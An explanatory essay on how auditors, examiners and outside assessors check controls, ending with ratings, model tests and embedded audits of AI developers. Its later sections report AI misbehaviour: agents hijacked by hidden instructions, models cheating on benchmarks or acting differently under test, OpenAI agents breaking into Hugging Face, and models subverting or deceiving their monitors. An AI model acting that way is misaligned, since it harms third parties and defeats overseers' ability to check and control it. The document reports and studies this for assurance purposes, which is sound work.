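The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker. After back-checkers visited one of an audit firm's clients in the comparison group, the firm's reports on other plants in that group became more accurate, presumably because it realised that someone might check those too. Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain why firms working under both systems reported differently in the two groups, since they could have spent the extra money on better audits everywhere.

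The researchers expect the effects of the changes to depend on one another. If the fee were guaranteed but nobody back-checked the work, an auditor could keep the money without measuring anything, or take a side payment from the plant. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, plants could still reward those with a reputation for leniency. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that paying them from a central fund would be enough by itself.

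### Differences between auditors

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. One of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms had carried them out in 66 countries, to check whether suppliers followed their customers' codes of conduct. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, as one would expect after Gujarat. They also recorded fewer when:

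- someone on the team had audited the supplier before;
- the team had less experience or less training;
- all the team's members were men.

An auditor who returns to a factory may look mainly at the problems they noticed last time, and may have become friendly with its managers. The effect of experience was harder to predict. Managers of auditors told the researchers that experience teaches useful techniques, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. But research on government inspectors had found that new inspectors tend to cite every breach, while experienced ones let minor breaches go.

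This study lacks the back-checks that made the Gujarat results convincing. The number of violations in a report depends on the factory as well as the auditor. A supplier may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the first set, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose customers pay. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2014), an earlier summary of the work, describes experienced and highly trained auditors as the most stringent. A count of recorded violations cannot prove that they are also the most accurate, though they may well be.

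If the differences do come from the auditors, paying the auditors centrally would not remove those differences. A buyer could reduce them by sending a trained team with no previous connection to the factory.

### Public examiners are not equally strict

Bank examiners don't depend on a bank to rehire them, but they can still disagree with each other about the same bank. Many US banks with a state charter have both a federal and a state supervisor, which take turns leading examinations. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how federal and state supervisors apply the same rules to the same bank.

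*Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. The published version (2014) attributes the difference to how much weight each regulator gave the local economy and, to some extent, to the regulators' resources. It found no support for self-interest as the cause, including the idea that state examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work for one later.

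A rating of 2 is therefore a somewhat better sign about a bank if a federal examiner gave it. An outsider who learns the rating would also want to know which regulator's turn it was to examine the bank.

### What stricter examiners did in the 2008 crisis

Correia and colleagues, who also measured how well ratings predict failure, used the rotation to estimate how strict supervision affects banks. Simply comparing banks that had federal examinations with banks that didn't would have been misleading, because federal examiners take a larger role when a bank is in trouble. Those banks would fail more often even if the examiners had no effect.

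The rotation allows a fairer comparison. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some of the banks whose examinations had been alternating had just had a state-led examination and were due a federal-led one. Others had just had a federal-led one and were due a state-led one. The two groups had similar ratings, size, profits, funding and capital before the crisis, so which supervisor came next was close to random. The researchers used a bank's place in the rotation to predict whether it would have a federal-led examination within 18 months of the collapse. They then estimated the effect of strict supervision using only the differences in federal examinations that the rotation had produced, an approach called an instrumental variable method.

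A federal examination early in the crisis worsened a bank's average rating by 0.22 of a grade and increased its chance of a rating of 3 or worse by 9.5 percentage points. The effect lasted for years because examiners with little time concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled.

The main results, for about 3,600 banks up to the end of 2013, were these:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of stricter supervision |
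|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points higher |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | 5.7 percentage points higher |
| Loss to the deposit insurance fund when a bank failed | 22% of the bank's assets | 9 percentage points lower |
| Change in total lending | 14% growth | 5.8% less lending |

Strict supervision made failure much more likely because examiners forced banks to admit losses and closed the insolvent ones sooner. *Inconsistent Regulators* instead associates lenient state regulators with higher failure rates. Both findings could be right, because leniency in good years may let banks take risks that later ruin them, and strict examiners in a crisis close banks that are already insolvent.

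The saving to the insurance fund is less certain. The estimate comes from only 116 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 19 percentage points. It also measures the saving per failed bank, and strict examiners closed more banks, probably including some healthier ones. Suppose that all banks are the same size, and that 2% fail under lenient supervision and cost the fund 27% of their assets, while 5.2% fail under strict supervision and cost it 18%. For every $100 of assets across all banks, including those that survive, the fund then loses 54 cents under lenient supervision and 94 cents under strict supervision. By 2013, strictness could therefore have raised the fund's total losses even if it lowered the cost of each failure. This example leaves out banks that lenient examiners kept open and that failed later at a greater cost.

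Closing a failing bank sooner can save money, because the bank may otherwise gamble with what it has left. Banks under stricter supervision failed about 430 days sooner, and Correia and colleagues estimate that this explains at most a third of their lower cost per failure. The estimate relies on the strong assumption that how quickly a bank failed did not depend on the size of its losses.

The reduction in lending hurt borrowers, although by the end of 2018 the researchers could no longer detect a gap. Banks that wanted to avoid admitting a loss would probably have made some of the missing loans to borrowers who couldn't repay. But lending also fell for ordinary businesses, which had defaulted less than property borrowers, so some sound borrowers probably got less credit. Correia and colleagues do not claim to know how strict examiners should be. Most of the banks were small, and supervision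 may work differently at large ones.

### What public payment can fix

When a public body chooses and pays the assessor, a firm cannot dismiss an assessor for being strict or shop around for a lenient report. There is good evidence from Gujarat that this is worth doing alongside other reforms. Auditors there wrote false reports even though they already needed professional qualifications, were subject to compulsory rotation and could be banned.

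However, public payment doesn't give an assessor a reason to work hard. The High Court brought in private auditors because public inspections had been disappointing, and auditors who were paid centrally still needed back-checks. Public payment also doesn't change the scoring criteria, so a publicly paid auditor would have given Jensen Farms the same 96%. And an examiner with no client to please may still be reluctant to act, out of concern for the local economy, as in the state agencies, or because colleagues want more proof, as at SVB.

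Back-checks are harder to arrange outside pollution control. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the readings, but a bank examiner or an assessor of an AI developer often has to make judgments, such as whether managers respond properly to warnings. A regulator could send a second team to repeat part of the work without seeing the first team's conclusions. This would catch an assessor who had invented results or hadn't done the work. But if both teams rely on the same documents and overlook the same fault, their conclusions will agree and the check won't reveal it.

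## What testing would show that a control works?

Even an assessor with no incentive to please a client has to decide what to test. Suppose a payments company bars its engineers from changing its live software until a colleague has reviewed and approved the change. The company relies on this approval to stop a careless or dishonest engineer from sending customers' money to the wrong accounts. Its engineers make about 10,000 changes a year.

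The approval can fail in two ways. An engineer can put a change live without approval, or a reviewer can approve a change they should have refused. Many tests can detect only one of these failures.

### From a written policy to a planted fault

Auditors of US listed companies test controls over financial reporting under *AS 2201*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It ranks four tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, these are inquiry (asking staff), observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. Inquiry alone isn't enough to conclude that a control is effective.

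The table extends this ranking to seven kinds of evidence. Only interviews, records and repeated reviews have a direct equivalent in the PCAOB's list, so the order of the others is a judgement.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The company requires approval, and names who may give it | Whether anyone follows the policy |
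| Interview | Staff know the rule and can explain it | Whether they follow it under pressure |
| Walk-through of one change | How the approval works, and where an engineer could get round it | How often it works |
| Inspection of records | The sampled changes had an approval on file before they went live | Whether the reviewer read them |
| Repeating the review | The reviewer made the right decision on the sampled changes | Whether they would catch a fault that the sample lacked |
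| Unannounced test | What staff do when they have had no time to prepare | What they do on other days |
| Planted fault | Whether reviewers catch a dangerous change of that kind | Whether they would catch a different kind |

In a walk-through, the assessor follows one change from the first request until it goes live, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questions people at each important step. The PCAOB considers this ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. It may also be enough to show that the control operates, depending on the risk. This makes most sense for automated controls. A computer set to block unapproved changes should block the thousandth as it blocked the first, so trying one unapproved change reveals a lot. The assessor then has to find out who can switch the block off.

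An assessor who inspects records should start from the changes that went live and look for the approval of each. If they start from the list of approvals, they will miss any change that skipped review. They should also prefer a time stamp from the company's systems to a signed form, which somebody could have filled in just before the inspection.

Repeating the review is better evidence, but it can still fail to expose a careless reviewer. Most changes are harmless, so a reviewer who approves everything unread will nearly always be right. If one change in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of 59 changes has about a 74% chance of containing no dangerous ones, in which case the assessor would agree with every decision the reviewer made.

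An assessor can avoid this problem by planting a fault. With permission from senior managers, and a safeguard that keeps the change from going live, the assessor submits a change that a competent reviewer should refuse. The company's own log takes less work to check and can provide a hint. If reviewers approved all 10,000 changes last year, either every change was sound or the reviewers weren't reading them.

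Surprise matters because staff can prepare for a visit they expect, as they reportedly did in Karachi. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the timing, type and extent of their tests from year to year so that clients cannot predict them. But the client still knows the auditor is coming, so this is a weaker safeguard than an unannounced test.

A test further down the table isn't always more useful. Catching one planted fault may show only that one reviewer was alert that day, while inspecting 300 records gives much better evidence of how often engineers skip approval. But if the planted fault gets through, that single test is important evidence that the control can fail. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is.

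### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the assessor picks changes at random, tests each one and finds no failures. If the approval fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the assessor can rule out high values of *p*. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

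(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives **p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a control that the company uses 10,000 times a year, it works out as follows:

| Random tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | about 1,130 |
| 59 | 5% | about 500 |
| 299 | 1% | about 100 |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a rough upper bound on the control's failure rate, not an estimate of the rate itself. A control with 25 clean tests may never fail, but those tests alone cannot rule out a thousand unapproved changes a year.

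A control that fails 10% of the time would pass 25 tests in a row about 7% of the time, and one that fails 1% of the time would do so about 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 11, so 25 clean tests divide the odds that a company has the worse of these two controls by that amount. If the failure rates are 2% and 1%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3. A small sample can therefore expose a control that people routinely ignore, but it does little to distinguish a good control from an excellent one.

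The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, so one failure in testing doesn't necessarily mean the control is ineffective. But to keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 5%, the assessor would need 93 tests with one failure, instead of 59 with none. They should choose the sample size before they start, because adding tests until the result looks good will produce a bound that is too low.

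Sampling is of little use where one failure could be a disaster. To support the claim that the approval fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the assessor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, three times the number of changes in a year. The company would do better to have a computer compare every live change with its approval, although this would find only missing approvals, not careless ones.

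The bound also gives all changes equal weight. If only 200 of the 10,000 changes affect the part of the system that releases payments, a random sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. The assessor should draw a separate sample from those 200, in keeping with the PCAOB's advice to concentrate on the areas of highest risk.

All these figures hold only if the assessor recognises every failure in the sample. If the assessor notices only 70% of failures, 59 clean results support an upper bound of about 7%, not 5%.

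### What breaks the calculation

The formula doesn't work if the company picks the sample. A company that ignored the rule for 2,000 of its 10,000 changes could still hand over 25 with perfect paperwork. It would pass whether its control was good or bad, so the reader would learn almost nothing from a pass. This can also happen by accident, when an assessor chooses at random from the company's list without knowing that it omits urgent fixes made at night.

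When failures share a cause, how the assessor samples matters. If they sample at random from the whole year, the bound holds for that year even if all the failures happened in one fortnight. But if they take all 59 changes from one week in March, when one conscientious reviewer was on duty, the result is closer to one observation than to 59. They would learn nothing about a fortnight in December when the approval system broke down and engineers worked around it.

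Shared causes of failure also undermine calculations that combine several controls. Suppose reviewers miss 1% of dangerous changes, and a separate monitor misses 1% of the suspicious payments that result. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous change in 10,000 gets past both. But if one administrator password can disable both, an attacker who steals it can avoid both checks. The PCAOB's list of factors that affect a control's risk includes how much the control relies on other controls. An assessor who tests the review and the monitor separately can pass both without noticing that one password can disable them.

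Random tests measure how often the approval fails in ordinary use, but an engineer who wants to steal will send the change to a colleague known to approve everything. An approval that fails 1% of the time across the company then fails almost every time for the thief. The PCAOB warns that controls over financial reporting are usually more likely to miss fraud than error, and tells auditors to consider whether managers can override the controls. To measure this risk, the assessor needs someone to try to defeat the approval. The risk is harder still to measure when the adversary can recognise a test, and some AI systems do behave differently under test.

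Finally, the bound applies to the period the assessor sampled. If the company replaces its approval software a month later, the 299 clean tests were of a control that no longer exists. An auditor who tests a control midyear must decide what further evidence to gather for the rest of the year. Under the PCAOB's standard, this depends partly on how much of the year remains and whether anything significant has changed. Where the risk is low, asking staff may be enough.

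Auditors may also do less testing in later years if the earlier results were good. This saves money when little has changed, but old test results, like bank ratings, can remain in use after changes have made them inaccurate.

### SOC 2 reports

Companies that handle other firms' data often give their customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an outside accountant assesses controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. There are two types of SOC 2 report, and they assess different things.

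A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. For the payments company, the accountant would decide whether the approval, as described and in place on 30 June, could achieve its purpose. A company can get a clean Type 1 report soon after it introduces a control, before there is much evidence of whether staff follow it.

A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a stated period, often six or twelve months. The accountant tests samples from that period and lists the tests and their results, including any exceptions. This makes it much better evidence that engineers actually get approval than a Type 1 report is. But a Type 2 report can still be based on a sample of 25, in which case the arithmetic above applies.

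An opinion about one date can leave out control failures from earlier in the year, even when the auditor has tested how the controls operate. Under *AS 2201*, the auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls as of the end of its financial year. If the company replaced a faulty control in September and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor does not have to test the old one for that opinion. A customer whose data the company held in May would need a report that covers May.

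Neither type of SOC 2 report covers what the company left out of scope. The payments company might leave out the emergency route that engineers use for urgent fixes, or the outside firm that hosts its servers. If 300 of its 10,000 changes go through the emergency route, a clean Type 2 report on the normal route is no evidence about those 300, which engineers probably made most hurriedly. Customers may also have to operate some controls themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

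Under *AS 2201*, an auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the client restricts the work. But for a SOC 2 report, a company can legitimately agree a narrow scope at the start and get a clean opinion on it, so the reader has to notice how narrow the scope is. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap of this kind at AI developers. They publish security certifications such as SOC 2, but there is little evidence that outside assurance extends to company-wide governance or to compliance with their own safety frameworks.

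### The allegations against Delve

The value of any such report depends on whether someone did the tests. Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company helped fake these documents by fabricating evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without checking.

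The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported a further claim that Delve's "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign certifiers. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer also alleged that Delve generated identical audit reports. Inc. reported that several clients, including the software company Lovable, had announced they were moving to rival platforms.

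Delve denies the allegations. It attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and its founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor". Karun Kaushik, its chief executive, also said Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. He offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Neither The Tech nor Hindustan Times reported a court ruling or an official finding on the allegations.

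Templates can reasonably explain similar descriptions of controls, since two companies that rent the same servers and use the same software will describe many of their controls in the same words. But templates would be a poor explanation for identical test results, which should depend on what an auditor found at each company.

A customer holding one report could hardly detect fraud of the kind alleged, since invented evidence can look as good on paper as real evidence. Someone with many reports would have a better chance. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should prompt scrutiny. If an honest audit has a 10% chance of finding at least one exception, the chance that 100 independent audits would find none is about 1 in 38,000. It therefore helps to know how often an auditor finds anything wrong, as with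 Primus Labs' audits of farms.

### What to look for in a favourable report

Brundage and colleagues want reports on AI developers to follow a standard structure that covers the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Someone reading a favourable report on any firm should first find out who chose and paid the assessor, and then look for six items:

- Scope: which sites, systems and risks the assessor covered, and which the firm excluded. The control that matters most to the reader may be among the exclusions.
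- Dates: whether the conclusion applies to one day or a period, and when that period ended.
- Tests done: whether the assessor read policies, inspected records or tried to defeat the control, how many cases they tested, and who picked them. "We tested the approval control" could describe a single interview.
- Exceptions found: how many tests failed, and why. A few exceptions with a clear explanation can be more reassuring than a perfect score from an assessor who never finds any.
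- Open findings: which known weaknesses the firm has yet to fix, and how long it has known about them. A clean overall opinion doesn't mean there are none, because auditors working under *AS 2201* do not have to search for weaknesses below the most serious class. The PCAOB tells auditors to judge a weakness by what could reasonably go wrong, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet.
- Changes since: new systems, new managers, rapid growth or a serious incident after the tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings on AI developers should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of these no longer holds. Few readers will find such a clause in an ordinary report, so they will have to ask the firm what has changed.

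## What do outside ratings and audits of AI developers examine?

An AI developer's controls include filters that block requests for help with weapons, monitoring of the company's own AI agents, and rules against releasing a model before it passes certain tests. To find out whether these work, an outsider needs to see internal records, talk to staff and try to defeat the controls. Few can do all three. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments of AI companies relied on public information and products that anyone could use.

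The main kinds of assessment are these:

| Assessment | What the assessor sees | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Public index | Published documents, answers to a questionnaire, scores on standard tests | Written policy and openness, with some testing of models |
| Security or management certificate | Internal records and staff, within an agreed scope | Whether the company follows a general standard |
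| Model test | A model or product, often only its answers | What the model can do, and sometimes whether its safeguards hold |
| Review of a risk report | The company's evidence and reasoning | Whether the company's argument is sound |
| Embedded assessment | Selected models, code, records and staff inside the company | Whatever question the two sides have agreed on |

### Grades from public information

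The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company 35 questions, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

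| Company | Overall (score) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
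| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

Only part of the overall grade measures a company's controls. Information sharing and risk assessment each count for a sixth of it. A company that raised its information-sharing grade from D to B would gain about 0.33 points overall, enough to go from a C to a C+, without changing its controls. One indicator records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a position on public policy.

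Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, its grade in the previous edition, and the institute has since added two indicators and a new expert.

The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the questionnaire. Some of the fall may reflect the missing answers, though the experts also criticised xAI's practices, including the lack of any procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision.

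An index like this can reveal some faults in a control's design, because an outsider can find them by reading about the control. For example, a rule that executives can set aside is a weak control even if nobody has set it aside yet. The institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the institute could not tell which internal body can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

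The indicator that comes closest to examining how controls operate is whether companies monitor and restrain the models they use internally. It falls under existential safety, the domain with the worst grades, and is based mainly on what companies have published or told the institute.

Agreement between indexes is weaker evidence when they share sources. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ranking of those frameworks, and used SaferAI's evidence as a reference. The institute's experts did their own scoring, but an error in that evidence could affect both sets of ratings.

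*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much companies disclose about their main models. It gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney got 14 each, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, so the companies already in the index did not necessarily become more secretive.

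Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports for the index. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). They scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced. Exame points out that the score measures what a company discloses, and that a secretive company can make a good model. A secretive company can also have good controls, so a company that reported weak monitoring would be more transparent than one that didn't disclose its strong monitoring.

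### Certificates

Some leading AI developers hire conventional security auditors for SOC 2 reports or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Such reports and certificates can be decent evidence about ordinary controls, such as whether the company removes the accounts of staff who leave. Brundage and colleagues consider such auditing mature but say that assessment of the security problems specific to AI is far less developed. One such problem is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief can then run the model without the developer's filters.

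ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer standard for how an organisation manages AI. Like OHSAS 18001, it requires processes such as risk assessment, so a company could follow them all and still accept a high risk. Researchers would struggle to compare certified and uncertified developers the way they compared workplaces, because few companies build the most capable AI models and the disasters people worry about most are too rare for a statistical comparison.

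### Tests of models

Government institutes and private evaluators test the models themselves, often shortly before release. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

In the best of these tests, evaluators try to defeat a control. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. The team found two new security flaws, which it first thought were useless because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. A real attacker could have remotely controlled the systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. This was good evidence that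 the protections could fail, but the account comes from OpenAI, which chose the examples to publish.

Many other tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. The results show how much harm would be possible if the controls failed, but not how likely they are to fail. Strong controls may make a model with a dangerous ability fairly safe, and a company whose model is too limited to do much damage may still have weak controls.

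A reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that testers rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. Most could send the model questions and read its answers, but rarely or never saw its training data or even basic documentation about how the company had trained it. Companies sometimes changed the model during the test, which invalidated earlier results.

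Public comparisons of models have improved since then. In late 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks (standard tests). iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from some of them. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In another, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted best, and 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model.

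Google had one model near the bottom of one list and another at the top of a different list, so one good result is little evidence about a developer's other models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which is a reason for some caution, although Nvidia's model did worst in the test of hidden instructions.

### Reviews of risk reports

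A risk report sets out a developer's argument and evidence that the risk from a model is acceptable. Some developers have asked outsiders to check the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It examined Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of a related safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI has invited outsiders to criticise drafts of a risk assessment for its gpt-oss models, whose weights it planned to release.

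These reviews can catch a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence, or an important risk that the company overlooked. They can catch false evidence only if the reviewer repeats the tests or inspects the original records. Brundage and colleagues add that companies' claims are often too vague to verify. An outsider can check the claim that a filter blocks 99% of a given set of requests, but not the claim that safeguards are "robust".

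Access is also of limited use without enough time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

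### Embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Accounts of the plan in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* give each organisation's task:

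| Assessor | Task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | The model, and partly the monitoring |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, and help to correct unwanted behaviour | The model |
| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed | The model |
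| METR, second assessment | Check whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour | The operation of a control |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient | The design of a control |
| Transluce, in 2027 | Study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model | The operation of a control |

METR's second assessment and Transluce's study of release decisions are the most relevant to whether OpenAI's controls work, but they were also the least advanced when OpenAI announced the programme. METR and OpenAI were still discussing the assessment's scope, and Transluce's study will not begin until next year.

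Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it does so when OpenAI's staff use it, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. They can see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI.

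OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because providing it is not technically feasible. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, Infobae reports. Apollo may publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, but OpenAI can restrict which supporting evidence becomes public. Readers can therefore learn what Apollo was not allowed to examine, which users of an ordinary safety certificate rarely can, but they may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

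The rules on talking to staff are a more serious weakness. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else contacts the assessors, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who knows that colleagues skip a safety check may not speak up if OpenAI will be told. Nobody has alleged threats like those workers in Karachi described, but an assessor should still be able to hear from people the company did not choose.

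Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes the same criticism more harshly. It quotes an OpenAI footnote saying that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to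 an employee's. The critics are right that the programme gives assessors less access than an employee has, but it gives them much more than most outside testers had in January.

The assessors also differ in how independent they can be. Goodfire will help improve OpenAI's models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly a consultant. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, which gives it useful knowledge of OpenAI's systems but may also make it more lenient, as familiarity seemed to do among supply-chain auditors. All four assessors need OpenAI's cooperation to continue.

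### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as encouraging self-harm.

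The paper's main argument is that auditors should assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. It describes four ways in which this happens:

- The auditor examines the best-known model, while staff use a riskier one internally.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone, but the system that combines them is not.
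- The public product is secure, but a thief could reach the model's weights through the company's internal systems.

Anyone who reads a good result for a single model should keep these in mind.

The four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor does to avoid such errors. They don't grade a company's safeguards, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that those safeguards are very poor.

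| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Questions to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
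| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about the models; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any concern | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
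| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; several independent teams; inspections of facilities at short notice | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. The paper gives an example of a conclusion this supports, which is that the auditor found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is about one model, and the paper acknowledges that some other industries would not call such a short engagement an audit.

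AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor properly tests whether controls operate. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and inspects the records of a release to see whether staff followed the rules. They also check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. The auditor would typically conclude that the company followed its release procedure for one particular model. They still assume that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

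An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them and has continuous access to its records. An AAL-4 auditor assumes no good faith on the company's part and uses methods borrowed from the verification of arms control treaties. One suggestion is that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

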